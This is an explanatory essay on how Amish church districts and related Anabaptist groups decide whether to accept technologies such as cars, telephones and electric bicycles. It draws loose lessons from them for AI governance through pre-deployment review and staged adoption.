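# How the Amish and Other Communities Decide on New Technologies, and What AI Governance Can Learn

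## Who the Amish are and why they decide on technology together

The Amish are a Christian people of Swiss and Alsatian origin who live mostly in the rural United States, travel by horse and buggy, and speak a German dialect among themselves. Outsiders know them best for the machines they do without. Each congregation decides for all its members whether they may buy a car or connect their houses to the power grid, and it can change its mind later.

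Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that about 421,200 Amish adults and children lived in North America in June 2026. The population doubles about every twenty years. Almost 60 percent live in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana. The college's *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (2026) lists 3,229 congregations in the United States and 56 in Canada, an average of roughly 130 people each.

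Both counts leave out churches that use the Amish name but whose members drive cars. It is therefore partly true by definition that the Amish forbid car ownership, since a congregation that accepts cars is no longer counted. This matters when someone cites the Amish as proof that a community can resist a technology.

### Origins

The Amish descend from the Anabaptists, a radical wing of the Protestant Reformation whose name means "rebaptisers". In January 1525 the city council of Zurich made infant baptism compulsory, and Conrad Grebel, Felix Manz and Georg Blaurock responded by baptising one another as adults. Infant baptism enrolled a child in both the church and the state's records, but the Anabaptists wanted a church of people who had chosen to join. Elizabethtown College's *Anabaptists* reports that the authorities executed as many as 2,500 of them in the movement's first century. The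 executions strengthened the survivors' belief that the true church would always be a minority living apart.

In 1693 Jakob Ammann, a preacher in Alsace, accused his fellow Anabaptists, by then known as Mennonites, of growing worldly. He complained that they followed fashion in dress, married outsiders, and failed to shun the people they had expelled. Shunning (*Meidung* in German) means limiting dealings with a baptised member whom the church has expelled. Most preachers in Switzerland and the Palatinate rejected Ammann's demands, and he excommunicated them. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline*, twenty of the twenty-three Alsatian ministers took his side, and their congregations became the Amish. Many emigrated to North America in two waves between about 1717 and 1861. The last Amish congregation in Europe merged with a Mennonite one in 1937.

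In America the scattered congregations drifted apart. Their ministers met several times between 1862 and 1878 to settle the differences, but failed. At the 1865 meeting the progressives refused to acknowledge a statement of church order. *Ordnungs Briefen of 1865, 1917, and 1939* (Raber, Sheets and Anderson, 2019), which translates the statement from German, describes it as the charter of the Old Order movement. The conservatives withdrew to keep the "old order" of their forebears, while most of the progressives eventually joined the Mennonites. In its broad sense, "Old Order Amish" now covers all the horse-and-buggy churches, even the New Order churches of 1966, which allow tractors in the field but still forbid members to own cars.

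These quarrels had little to do with machines. Until about a century ago, many rural Amish used much the same technology as their neighbours, according to a summary on the website Peaceful Societies of a 2007 article by Jameson Wetmore, a scholar of technology at Arizona State University. When cars, mains electricity and household appliances arrived, the churches began to discuss each new technology in meetings they already held for other reasons. The Amish process grew out of an older practice of church discipline, which is one reason it is hard to say how much of it would work elsewhere.

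### Congregations and their rules

The Amish have no headquarters or national church authority. Each church district has the final say. Elizabethtown College's *Organization* describes a district as a congregation of twenty to forty households whose boundaries may be roads or streams. Members worship every other Sunday in one another's homes, so a district divides when it outgrows its houses. Its leaders are a bishop, two or three preachers and a deacon, all unpaid. Both men and women nominate married men as candidates. Each candidate then picks up a hymnbook from a bench, and the Amish believe that God chooses the man whose book contains a slip of paper with a Bible verse. He generally serves for life.

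Each district lives by its *Ordnung*, German for "order", a body of rules that members mostly learn by practice and word of mouth. The *Ordnung* covers dress and leisure as well as machines. Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* lists things that Old Order churches forbid, including owning a car, television, radio or personal computer, drawing electricity from public lines, attending high school, joining the military and initiating a divorce. A rule about telephones has the same standing as a rule about hats, and members have promised to keep both.

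They make that promise at baptism, usually between the ages of 18 and 22, and it binds them for life. Young people who leave before baptism face no formal penalty, while those who take the vow and later abandon it face excommunication and shunning, as Elizabethtown College's *Religious Rituals* explains. Members take Communion each spring and autumn, but only when they are at peace with one another. Beforehand, they hold a council meeting to review the *Ordnung* and recommit to it.

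Districts that have similar rules and recognise one another form an affiliation. Their ministers may preach in one another's services, and their members may marry across districts. Scholars disagree about how many affiliations there are. Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt counted more than forty in 2013, defining an affiliation as two or more districts with similar rules and at least twenty years of shared history. Petrovich (2017), in *More Than Forty Amish Affiliations*, objected that this definition splits groups that are in full fellowship with one another, and counted six major affiliations and a handful of outliers. Petrovich's count is probably more useful for questions about technology, because it follows which churches accept one another's discipline. However affiliations are counted, each district makes its own rules, though it may consult its neighbours.

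The results vary so much that almost any general statement about the Amish is true only of most of them. Power lawn mowers are acceptable in some regions and forbidden in others. Elizabethtown College's *Diversity* mentions one affiliation that allows women only foot-powered sewing machines and another that lets them use battery power.

### The beliefs behind the limits

The central Amish value is *Gelassenheit*, which Elizabethtown College's *Communal Values* translates roughly as yielding oneself to a higher authority. That authority is God, but the Amish also speak of giving themselves up to the church, and they put the welfare of the community above the choices of any one member. Someone who gives up the convenience of a telephone because the church asks is therefore practising a virtue, and may do so without being persuaded that the telephone was harmful.

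The second belief is separation from the world, which goes back to the persecutions. The Amish take literally the biblical command to live in the world without belonging to it. They call everyone else "English" and expect the majority to live wrongly, so they don't consider it a reason to buy something that all their neighbours have bought it.

They also hold that people should accept their limits. When the historian Steven Nolt asked an Amish bishop what was wrong with motor transport, the bishop answered that a horse gets tired and its owner has to stop, whereas a car or a tractor can go all day, and people are not made for that. *You hold the whole world in your hand*, Nolt's article on mobile phones, recounts the exchange and argues that the Amish care less about a machine's efficiency, the usual measure of its worth, than about what it does to social life. They also consider how technology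 affects work, and Amish leaders told Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, that they worried about new technology weakening people's sense of purpose.

The Amish set these limits together because they believe that individuals are weak and find the strength to live rightly only in the company of others who are trying to do the same. Nolt reports a talk that an Amish businessman gave in 2014 to teenagers and young adults near Lancaster, Pennsylvania. The man had given up a mobile phone he once used for work. He said he could have told them to keep the Lord in their hearts and choose well, but people cannot reliably choose well on their own. He worried about pornography, idle chatter and the privacy of the device. When people carry an internet phone, those who might help them choose well cannot see the choices they make on it.

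### The car and the power line

The Amish can restrict a machine without considering it evil. Nolt quotes a handbook from an Amish publisher, which says that "the use of the automobile is hardly wrong in itself". The handbook objects that free use of the car leads family members to head off in all directions and live more or less separate lives. Congregations whose members all live within a buggy ride of one another would also scatter. Wetmore adds that people could use cars to outshine their neighbours, which they can't do with buggies because buggies look much alike and travel at ten or twelve miles an hour. Most churches let members ride in cars and hire non-Amish drivers, within limits. Someone who must arrange each trip with a driver depends on another person and travels less freely than a car owner.

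A town with no shared religion could accept much of the case against the car. One family with a car gains convenience and does little harm. But once most families have one, neighbours are no longer close at hand for anyone, including the people who kept their horses. The first buyer has no reason to consider that loss, and no single household can prevent it by going without a car, so households have a reason to decide together.

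The Amish object to the power grid, though most do not object to electricity itself. They run calculators, fans, cash registers and buggy lights from batteries, and some charge the batteries from solar panels. A public line, as Nolt explains, brings unlimited power into every room. The family has then in effect accepted new appliances before anyone has discussed them. The Amish instead decide first whether a device is worth having and then find a way to power it, such as a battery for a clock or propane for a refrigerator. Carpentry shops often run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine, and a minister in Wetmore's article notes that no Amish person has yet worked out how to run a television on it. The rule against the grid thus limits a general-purpose supply so that the Amish can still decide about many devices later.

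Effects on the community do not fully explain Amish decisions about technology, unless the term is defined broadly. Wetmore finds that the Amish also keep some technologies because they set the Amish apart. The buggy slows its driver down and also shows everyone on the road that the driver is Amish. Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013) likewise describes distinctions that look silly to outsiders, such as the one between 12-volt current from a battery and 110-volt current from the grid, as adaptations that have slowed social change and kept the outside world at a distance. Such a rule can serve these purposes even if the thing it forbids is harmless. Secular regulators would find it much harder to defend a rule for that reason.

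The Amish accept some modern technology, contrary to the common belief that they reject it. They buy gas grills and modern shop tools, they use modern medicine, and Amish mechanics build new machines to fit the rules. The man whose refusal of a mobile phone opens Nolt's article holds patents and owns a workshop with state-of-the-art machining equipment. Permissions are still changing. *Electric bicycles join horse-drawn buggies in Iowa Amish communities* (Swander, 2025) reports that a New Order church in Iowa lifted its ban on bicycles and that electric ones soon appeared on the road alongside the buggies. Amish churches refuse some technologies outright, most clearly television, but Nolt finds few that every church rules out. Treating the Amish as sages is also a mistake. Boyer (2008) traced idealised media images of them back to the 1950s and warned that such images distort and oversimplify,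 and that politicians can exploit them.

### The question for AI

Governments, companies and professions now have to decide whether to allow the use of AI systems, on what terms, and what to do when one turns out badly. The Amish case might inform two kinds of decision, pre-deployment review and staged adoption. Pre-deployment review is the examination of an AI system before release by someone who can delay, limit or refuse it. An examiner who can only publish findings does not meet this definition. Staged adoption means extending a system's use step by step, with each step depending on the results of the last. A hospital might try a system on one ward and go on to a second only if the first ward's results were good. If the hospital had fixed the dates for all its wards in advance, that would be a slow rollout rather than staged adoption.

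The comparison between AI governance and Amish practice is loose. A church district decides what its own members may own and use, but has no say over what a car maker sells to everyone else. Pre-deployment review, by contrast, applies to the maker. Staged adoption is closer to Amish practice because the group that decides also lives with the result.

What outsiders can learn from the Amish depends on which parts of their process work because of how they are designed, and which work only because of who the Amish are. A fixed date for reviewing old permissions seems to be a matter of design, and any institution could set one. A lifelong vow is part of who the Amish are, as is a congregation of 130 people who worship in one another's houses and can see what is in the barn. Much of the process falls somewhere between, and the Amish case alone cannot show whether the procedures or the faith make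 it work, because the Amish always combine them. Other communities help to separate the two. Rabbis who approve phones also work among believers, but under a different kind of authority, and city councils that review laboratories or surveillance equipment have no common faith to rely on. If a practice also works for the councils, it probably does not depend on the vow.

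## How a church district makes a rule, and what happens when members disagree

Members work out rules about new machines at the council meeting before each Communion and in ordinary conversation, where they probably do most of the deciding. By the time a device comes up at a council meeting, members may have talked about it for years, and some may already own one.

### From conversation to Communion

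Nolt describes districts responding to new devices through a loose mixture of discussion, respect for custom, everyday practicality and attention to what neighbouring districts think. The neighbours matter because they might stop recognising a district that changed much faster than they did. No committee examines a new device when a member first brings one home. In Nolt's account, districts rely on oral tradition and the wish to stay in fellowship, where other denominations rely on headquarters and paid staff.

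The bishop decides whether and when the question goes before the members. Members usually consider it at the council meeting, two weeks before Communion. *Council Meeting in the Amish Church* describes the day. It appears on Amish America, a website where Erik Wesner, who is not Amish, reports on visits to the settlements. A long sermon runs from the creation and the flood to the resurrection and centres on Matthew 18, a chapter on humility, forgiveness and dealing with sin in the church. Non-members then go outside, including members' unbaptised teenagers. The *Abstellung*, which roughly means "putting away" or "placing off-limits", is next. The ministers go through clothing, technology and limits on work, and the church deals with members who have broken the rules.

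Most districts have no written *Ordnung* to read from. In Amish America's *How do Amish review the unwritten Ordnung?*, an Amish man in northern Indiana says that the bishop goes over the guidelines from memory, with help from the other ministers. The same page quotes Kraybill, Johnson-Weiner and Nolt, who observe that an unwritten code "privileges the memory of older people". They also distinguish between implicit and explicit parts of the *Ordnung*. The implicit rules, such as that members drive buggies and that men wear beards without moustaches, need no discussion because everyone knows them. The explicit rules, which members do discuss, cover new devices and old taboos that someone has begun to test.

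Some churches do write rules down. When people from several communities start a new settlement, they may record the points on which their home churches differed, as the Amish of Daviess County, Indiana, did in 1871. The church at Belle Center, Ohio, has a one-page *Ordnung*, read aloud twice a year, according to a reader of Amish America whose son joined the church. The page doesn't cover everything. When the son picked out shoes with Velcro straps, his Amish friends had to tell him that members' shoes must have laces.

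Each member then agrees to the *Ordnung* in person. The same father passed on his son's description of this. The ministers go round the room and bend down to each member, who whispers a memorised statement in the minister's ear. The wording varies a little from person to person. In his own statement, the son first agrees fully to the *Ordnung* and says he wishes to take Communion with everyone in the church. He then asks for help with his weaknesses, and for correction if he has offended anybody. He nearly went to his first council meeting without knowing he would have to speak, but a seventeen-year-old workmate spelled out the words for him phonetically.

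This is closer to renewing a vow than to casting a ballot, and a member who withholds assent affects the whole church. If a serious quarrel is unresolved, the church may postpone Communion and the ordination of ministers. Someone who strongly objects to a new permission therefore has considerable leverage. Using it takes courage, because the objector would be delaying the most important service of the Amish year just after hearing a sermon on humility.

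It is hard to establish how much agreement a change needs. Nolt writes that each baptised man and woman has an equal vote, and mentions anecdotal evidence that women's opinions have sometimes been decisive, but he gives no threshold. According to Knowledge (XXG), a site that copies Wikipedia, the *Ordnung* stays as it was if two or more people reject a change. That is a poor source for a rule that supposedly holds in more than 3,000 self-governing congregations. But the rule fits the whispered assent and the threat to Communion, which would both be odd if a bare majority could approve a change. The Amish standard is probably near consensus, with each district judging how much dissent it can accept.

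Members who want a change have to make the case for it. Since the formal review mostly reaffirms what the district already does, members who like an old rule need only stay silent. This process is much better at protecting old rules than at dealing with new things, because a district without a custom has nothing to reaffirm, and a vague custom leaves members room to interpret it. Nolt gives the example of a district that confirms its ban on telephones in the house without saying how far from the house a shared telephone must be. It might be at the end of the lane, or in a shop right beside the kitchen. The church gradually accepts what some members do when they test a limit like this, while others have to stop after months or years.

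### What a bishop can and cannot do

According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, a bishop's main power is choosing which questions the members vote on. He does not impose the rules from above, but he may refuse to take up a technology at all. Nolt likewise writes that bishops cannot make decisions for the church but do manage the agenda of members' meetings. They can slow a change by delaying its formal ratification, or let one happen by ignoring it.

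In other descriptions, the ministers have more power. Elizabethtown College says that church leaders update the regulations, "usually with input from district members", which makes it sound as if members only advise. The man from northern Indiana says that when members dispute a guideline, the bishop, ministers and deacon decide on the most practical solution. These accounts may be compatible, because ministers could interpret an existing guideline on their own and still need the members to change it. Practice surely also varies between bishops. Even in Nolt's account, the members don't decide alone, because whoever controls what comes to a vote can delay a popular change for years.

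When a bishop keeps a question about technology off the agenda, the effect depends on whether the district already has a rule. If many members want milking machines in a district that forbids them, the ban stays. But if members start buying a device that no rule mentions, they are free to go on buying it, and it may be in half the barns before anyone votes. By then it is in practice up to the objectors to persuade their neighbours to give up something they have paid for. So a church can be slow and conservative in its meetings and still take up some machines quickly, and much technological change in Amish life happens without any decision.

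Choosing ministers by lot also keeps views on technology from deciding who is chosen. According to Elizabethtown College's *Leadership*, a man typically enters the lot when three or more members nominate him, and five or more candidates usually take part. A few members who want tractors can therefore nominate a sympathetic man, but the slip of paper in the hymnbook determines who serves, so no faction can install its own minister. Because of the lot, nobody campaigns for the job by promising to allow something, and a district may get a minister much stricter or more relaxed than most of its members.

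### The electric bicycle in Holmes County

Holmes County, Ohio, is a good place to see how these procedures work. About half the county's people are Amish, and they belong to more than 300 churches that range from ultraconservative to quite progressive. Electric bicycles are very appealing there because the county's hills make ordinary bicycles hard to ride.

Employers brought in the first e-bikes. David Kline, the bishop of an Old Order church near Mount Hope that permits them, told Forbes that the owners of woodworking shops and similar businesses bought e-bikes for workers who lived five to ten miles away, which cost less than hiring someone to pick the workers up by car. He said that e-bikes "slipped in the backdoor before we were aware of it", in an interview that Amish America's *Ohio's Amish Country* quotes at length. A reader who signed as K. Miller disagreed, saying that the ministers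 knew what e-bikes were when they allowed them. Wesner guessed that both had happened, which seems likely among 300 churches with separate ministers.

The bikes spread fast. David Mullet, an Old Order member, started E-bikes of Holmes County as a part-time business in 2016, went full-time later that year and then added a second store, according to Amish America's *The Amish & E-bikes*. Magnum, the leading brand in the area, reports selling around 10,000 e-bikes in the county over ten years. Most cost $1,500 to $2,000, while Wesner puts a buggy at roughly $10,000, not including the horse. At Keim Lumber, in the village of Charm, hundreds of e-bikes recharge while their owners work. Jalopnik's *Some Amish Communities Are Adopting E-Bikes Instead Of Horses* quotes the firm's Amish sales director as saying that his e-bike had cut 45 minutes from his commute and given him more time with his family.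 He had ridden 3,400 miles in a year and a half.

Existing rules posed few obstacles to e-bikes. Many Amish churches had long accepted the bicycle, and as Wesner notes, an e-bike is a bicycle with a motor. Owners can charge the battery from a solar panel or a generator, so they don't need a connection to the grid. E-bikes also replace hired cars. Mullet says that people who would once have needed a driver now ride eight or ten miles to work. Electrek's *Believe it or not, more Amish than ever are switching to electric* (2025) presents this as a way for the Amish to rely less on outsiders.

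An e-bike makes a person less dependent on outsiders, which supports the Amish aim of separation from the world. But it also makes them less dependent on family and neighbours and lets them leave alone at any moment without harnessing a horse, which weakens the limits on individual movement. A district has to decide whether it cares more about separation or about those limits.

Mart Miller is the bishop of another Old Order church near Mount Hope, and his district rejects e-bikes. He told Forbes that faster travel would eventually lead to the car. Some parents no longer own a horse and buggy, he said, so their children will not learn to use one. He also disliked the helmets and cycling clothes, although he did not blame riders for wearing them. Kline is also wary of what technology can do to a community. In the same article he said that the Model T had destroyed thousands of small communities,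 and that the car was the first technology to make the Amish stop and ask what it would do to theirs. The two bishops seem to apply the same test but disagree about whether people who get used to an e-bike will go on to want a car.

Miller's point about horses does not depend on that prediction. If the church later withdraws permission for e-bikes, a family that has sold its horse cannot easily obey, and a generation that never learned to drive a buggy would find it even harder. The district could still reverse its decision in principle, but doing so would become steadily more difficult.

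The churches have ended up with different rules. Miller's district forbids e-bikes. So does the "Dan" church, also called the Andy Weaver affiliation, according to a reader of Amish America who had asked a member. Jalopnik reports that roughly two-thirds of Amish churches now allow them, but that figure probably refers to Holmes County. It can hardly be true of the Amish as a whole, since Nolt told Forbes that very few Amish people in Lancaster County, the home of the largest affiliation, ride bicycles of any kind. Doing without them has long helped set the Amish apart there, he said.

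Allowing e-bikes has not settled the matter. On a visit in December 2025, Wesner saw more e-bikes than buggies on the county's roads. Amish America's *One Month After an Amish Man Was Killed on an E-Bike* reports that Jason Yoder, a 30-year-old Amish man, died in early March 2026 when he was riding an e-bike and was caught in a chain-reaction crash on a Holmes County highway. On 6 April, state representative Mark Hiner told the county commissioners that his office was getting more and more calls about e-bike safety, according to Your Ohio News' *Hiner, Holmes Commissioners discuss improving e-bike safety*. They discussed bicycle lanes, turn signals and a safety course, and Hiner hoped to avoid a new law. A woman who drives Amish workers for a living commented on Wesner's article that her passengers complain about e-bikes more than she does, and that she once had to reach 50 miles an hour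 to overtake one.

Each district decided only whether its own members could use e-bikes. But the danger on the road also affects car drivers, tourists and buggy passengers from churches that rejected the bikes, and none of them had a vote in the districts that allowed e-bikes. Districts also cannot widen roads. The county therefore had to take up the issue after the churches had decided.

### When members cannot agree

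The easiest response to a disagreement is to wait. If the disputed thing is already forbidden, it stays forbidden while people go on talking, and the bishop only has to leave it off the agenda. This may be the most common outcome, though it is also the least likely to leave a record.

Silent tolerance is the equivalent for things that members already use, and mobile phones spread this way. In the early 1990s, Amish building contractors began to carry them on sites that had no landline yet. One Amish man told Nolt that mobiles became "okay 2.0" because business landlines were acceptable. By 2015, mobile phones had been fairly common around Shipshewana, Indiana, for at least ten years. The Lancaster parents who invited a businessman to warn their teenagers about phones in 2014 knew that many of the teenagers had one. A good number of the parents had one too.

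A device that a church tolerates may later gain functions the church never agreed to. Churches that had overlooked portable telephones found a few years later that the phones took photographs and, after 2007, that they opened the internet, which the churches had firmly rejected. Some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania then compromised. Members gave up their mobiles and got a wireless box that connects an ordinary cordless handset to the phone network. The box runs on a battery and can be taken to a building site, but it cannot send texts or open web pages. Those who disliked mobiles had to accept that such a handset might end up in the house more easily than a landline would. The compromise worked because the districts considered calls and the internet separately instead of arguing about the phone as a whole.

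Families can also move to a place whose rules suit them better, and they know what other places allow. For years, Amish neighbours of the Iowa writer Mary Swander complained that people in Indiana could ride bicycles on paved roads while they sat in buggies and choked on gravel dust. Once the New Order church in Iowa allowed bicycles, Swander writes in News From The States, the Old Order had to enforce its ban among members who could now see their Amish neighbours riding past.

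When none of this works, a church may split. One of the clearest splits over a machine happened among the Old Order Mennonites of Pennsylvania, who are close relatives of the Amish. According to Penn State University Press's description of a book about them, Bishop Moses Horning decided to endorse the car after years of debate. On a Sunday in May 1927, half the congregation at the Groffdale church refused the Communion wine he offered. Those who broke away became the Wenger Mennonites, who kept the horse and buggy.

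The publisher says the group grew from fifty dissenters to 16,000 people in just under eighty years. That would mean doubling about every ten years, roughly twice as fast as the Amish, who have very large families. Either many other people joined, or the fifty were only the first to leave. The second seems more likely if half of a congregation refused the wine on a single morning.

At Groffdale, the people who broke away wanted the stricter rule. Another division in 1927, in Somerset County, Pennsylvania, produced a more lenient church, the Beachy Amish, named after Bishop Moses Beachy. Its members kept plain dress but soon adopted cars and electricity, as the World Religions and Spirituality Project notes. Old Order churches look so united against the car partly because many people who would have voted for it belong to churches like the Beachy Amish.

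The New Order churches that separated in the 1960s have lasted, but most Amish people did not join them. In 2011 Kraybill, Johnson-Weiner and Nolt counted 61 New Order districts among 1,913 Amish districts, or about 3 percent. The New Order churches are still counted among the horse-and-buggy Amish, but they differ among themselves about other technology. The largest New Order group does not farm with tractors, and only some of the churches allow mains electricity.

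Amish quarrels were seldom only about machines, even where machines are what outsiders notice. *Realignment and Division in the Amish Community of Allen County, Indiana* (2013) traces a New Order split in 2005 to a conflict between evangelical theology and the Old Order view of the world. The two sides fought over young adults' behaviour, Bible studies in the home, which churches to recognise, and what the *Ordnung* was for. In Ohio, the Andy Weaver churches broke away in the 1950s over shunning. When the Troyer church left the very conservative Swartzentruber Amish in 1932, one of the issues was hat brims. A list of splits "over technology" would thus exaggerate how often technology caused them. People who already disagree about salvation or the authority of the ministers will probably disagree about tractors too, and the disagreement about tractors is easier to see.

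Splitting a district restores agreement because the members on each side can honestly agree to its rules. Few other bodies can do this. City residents who disagree about police cameras, for example, cannot split into two cities with different rules, because they share the same streets.

### What the differences between churches can teach

After more than a century of local rules and occasional splits, Amish affiliations differ widely in which technologies they allow. The table shows seven technologies in eight affiliations, taken from a larger comparison of fifteen technologies in eighteen affiliations. The strictest affiliations are at the top. "Some" means that practice varies within the affiliation. The district counts are for 2011 and come from Kraybill, Johnson-Weiner and Nolt.

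| Affiliation | Districts | Motorised washing machine | Chain saw | Indoor flush toilet | Mechanical refrigerator | Milking machine | Power lawn mower | Tractor for fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swartzentruber | 119 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Buchanan/Medford | 140 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Milverton, Ontario | 12 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
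| Andy Weaver ("Dan") | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Holmes Old Order | 147 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | No | Some | No |
| Elkhart-LaGrange | 177 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Some | Some | No |
| Lancaster | 291 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | No |
| Kalona, Iowa | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of all Amish who use it | | 97% | 75% | 70% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 6% |

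In the table, each affiliation seems to be a little further along in adopting technology than the one before. The Amish man from northern Indiana takes roughly this view, saying that the Amish have been modernising all along, usually ten to thirty years behind the rest of America. A reader of Amish America objected that telephones in the home, mains electricity and private cars are all far more than thirty years old, and most Amish people still do without them.

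The rules on particular machines don't fit a ladder from strict to modern well either. The Milverton churches in Ontario allow milking machines but not indoor toilets. The Lancaster Amish allow refrigerators and milking machines, yet few of them ride even a pedal bicycle. The main Holmes County affiliation forbids milking machines, although e-bikes are common in the county. The Amish of Kalona may plough with tractors, but most Old Order families around the town do not ride bicycles, according to an Iowa City newspaper quoted by Amish America. You can't tell from how modern a church is in general whether it will allow a particular machine. That depends more on local work and terrain, and on which objects the members have come to see as marks of being Amish.

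These differences are useful to the Amish. A district considering e-bikes can look at Holmes County and see both the shorter commutes and the families without horses. Outsiders can also see what is possible. The Swartzentruber churches have grown under rules that forbid refrigerators and indoor toilets, from 64 districts in 2000 to 119 districts in 15 states in 2011.

It is much harder to learn what a permission causes. Suppose someone compares Kline's church with Miller's in ten years and finds that more young people from Kline's have left for churches that allow cars. The e-bikes may have given them a taste for speed, or their families may already have worked in shops and factories instead of on farms, which would explain both why employers bought them e-bikes and why their children left. A controlled experiment would separate these explanations by assigning e-bikes to districts at random.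 But among the Amish, the members who most want a permission are the ones who press for it, and people who dislike a district's rules can move or decline baptism.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Teenagers in a strict district see their neighbours' e-bikes every day, so e-bikes influence the strict district too. Churches also tend to adopt several machines together, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a refrigerator from that of a lawn mower. And if Miller is right about where e-bikes lead, the churches that provide the evidence will no longer be counted in Amish statistics.

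A fairer comparison might use two neighbouring districts that formed when one district grew too large and split. They begin with the same *Ordnung* and similar families. If one later allows a machine and the other does not, an observer could learn more from comparing their households than from comparing Kalona with the Swartzentrubers. This would still not be an experiment, because each district would choose its own rule, and a family that badly wanted the machine could move to the district that allowed it.

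## Trying a technology first and withdrawing it

A district considering a new machine can learn from other Amish churches and from the rest of the country, most of which usually has the machine already. A few of the district's own members may be using it too.

### Watching everyone else

"The Amish use us as an experiment," Wetmore says in Quartz's *The Amish can teach us how to take power back*. They see what a technology does to the rest of society and then decide whether they want it. When Wetmore asked an Amish man why the Amish don't use cars, the man told him to look at what cars had done to non-Amish society. He also asked if Wetmore knew his neighbours' names, and Wetmore admitted that he didn't.

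The churches could not have known this when they ruled on the car, because they banned it while it was still new, expensive and unreliable. In *Amish Hackers*, an essay on The Technium about his visits to Amish communities, former Wired editor Kevin Kelly writes that the churches could see drivers leaving to shop and sightsee in other towns when they might have been visiting relatives or the sick. That was some evidence, but much less than the Amish have now. By about 1940 the Amish of Lancaster County were defending the ban with newer arguments, especially about what young people would do if they had cars. Watching outsiders seems to have played a larger part in keeping the ban than in the original decision.

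The Amish can watch what happens to outsiders when nearly everyone has a technology, without taking the risk themselves. Wetmore told Quartz that Americans sacrifice 30,000 to 40,000 lives a year for car travel. He also said that the Amish benefit from risks other people have taken, as when they go to hospital with cancer.

But outsiders' experience is hard to interpret. The Americans who stopped knowing their neighbours had also bought televisions and moved away for work, so nobody can say how much of the change the car caused. The Amish also expect the outside world to go wrong, so they may be too quick to blame its technology.

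### The supposed fifty-year delay

To Kelly, the Amish seem to live about fifty years behind everyone else. He writes that by the time they accept something, it is cheap and stable, and its benefits and drawbacks are clear. If that were generally true, the Amish would have little need for their own trials.

Little evidence supports the figure. Kelly offers a chart from the book *Living Without Electricity*, but even he sees only "the hint of a delay pattern" in it. His claim also leaves out technologies the Amish still refuse, such as the car.

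Other technologies reached Amish farms quickly. Bt corn, which is genetically modified to produce a toxin against an insect, the corn borer, went on sale in the United States in 1996. When Kelly wrote his essay about thirteen years later, Amish farmers were already keen on it. The borer topples stalks, and the Amish have to pitch broken stalks into the thresher by hand. One elderly man told Kelly he would help his sons with the harvest only if they planted Bt corn. MIT Technology Review also describes many Amish farmers as enthusiastic users of genetically modified seed. The Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way* lists LED buggy lights and battery-powered hand tools among the things many churches have accepted more recently.

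The Amish adopted some technologies within a few years and others after decades, and they still refuse a few. They may be quickest to accept those that help them carry on as before. Bt corn, for example, let farmers keep their old harvesting equipment instead of buying expensive modern machinery that none of them wanted. When a church accepts a technology this early, outsiders have had little time to discover its problems, so the church has to learn about them from its own members.

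### Ivan and his bishop

Kelly illustrates this with a typical enthusiast he calls Ivan, who is always the first to try a new gadget. Ivan works out how the gadget fits Amish life and asks his bishop if he may try it. The bishop agrees, provided that Ivan is ready to give it up if it hurts others or doesn't help him. Ivan's family, neighbours and bishops then watch what happens, and the bishops can still say no years later.

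This is trial use, in which a few members use a technology while others watch, on the understanding that the church may withdraw it. Other accounts of Amish practice leave out the request for permission. In Wetmore's example, a man fed up with axes starts using a chainsaw. He gets some stern looks, and the members discuss chainsaws at their next half-yearly meeting. In *Look Who's Talking*, Rheingold (1999) likewise describes a daring member who starts using something new. Others adopt it, and reports of the results spread. Donald Kraybill told Michigan Public (2013) that people try new technologies first and leaders then decide whether they are acceptable.

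Ivan has promised to give up his gadget, but the man with the chainsaw has made no promise beyond his baptismal vow. Both patterns occur, though using a technology without asking first is probably more common.

Kelly contrasts Ivan's bargain with the precautionary principle, which in his version forbids a new technology until someone proves it harmless. He writes that the Amish let enthusiasts try a technology until it proves harmful. Official versions of the principle are usually milder than Kelly's. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

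The contrast is also too sharp for the Amish. Kelly writes that their default answer to new things is no, and Nolt writes that the burden of proof is always on change. Both statements are consistent with Ivan's trial if the permission is only for Ivan and everyone else must still wait. Under Kelly's strict version of precaution, Ivan could not start at all, but nobody can find out how telephones affect Amish visiting habits until some Amish people have them.

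The Amish refuse some things without a trial. An old man called Henry told Kelly, "If I had a TV, I'd watch it." He thought he knew himself well enough not to need a trial. Refusing in advance makes the most sense when a short trial could do lasting damage, or when the people trying the technology would lose the will to stop.

Ivan is a poor test subject in some ways. He likes gadgets, he volunteered, and he knows that his bishop is watching him, so he may use the device more carefully than anyone after him. Some harms also appear only when many people have the device. One telephone, for example, does not produce much gossip. A district can learn from a small trial how a device fits into an Amish household, and from the outside world what happens when almost everyone owns one. It needs both kinds of evidence, but neither shows what happens when a whole Amish community uses the device.

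### The telephones of Lancaster County

The Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, nearly filled that gap by accident. *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003) counts fourteen telephone companies that promoters founded in the county between 1898 and 1912. Farmers also strung private party lines along fence posts, each shared by four to six neighbours, any of whom could pick up the receiver and listen to the others.

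Some Amish families installed telephones at home. *Technological Prudence* (Miller, 2011) reports that the churches did nothing about it for roughly ten years. Nobody had asked for a trial or set a date to review the results.

In an Old Order man's account, quoted in Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone*, two women were talking on the telephone about a third, who had picked up her own receiver and heard them. The quarrel eventually came before the church. The bishops and ministers concluded that if members were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. In 1910 the Amish households disconnected their service.

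The evidence for this story is thin. Rheingold heard it from several Amish people and reports that Diane Zimmerman Umble, the historian of these disputes, traced it to a memoir written in 1986 by an Amish man born in 1897. He would have been about thirteen when the telephones were removed. Nolt describes a series of conflicts over gossip, which is a more believable reason for such a large step than one unlucky call. Umble also dates the height of the Amish debate to 1909 and 1910, so church leaders may already have been arguing about telephones when the women quarrelled.

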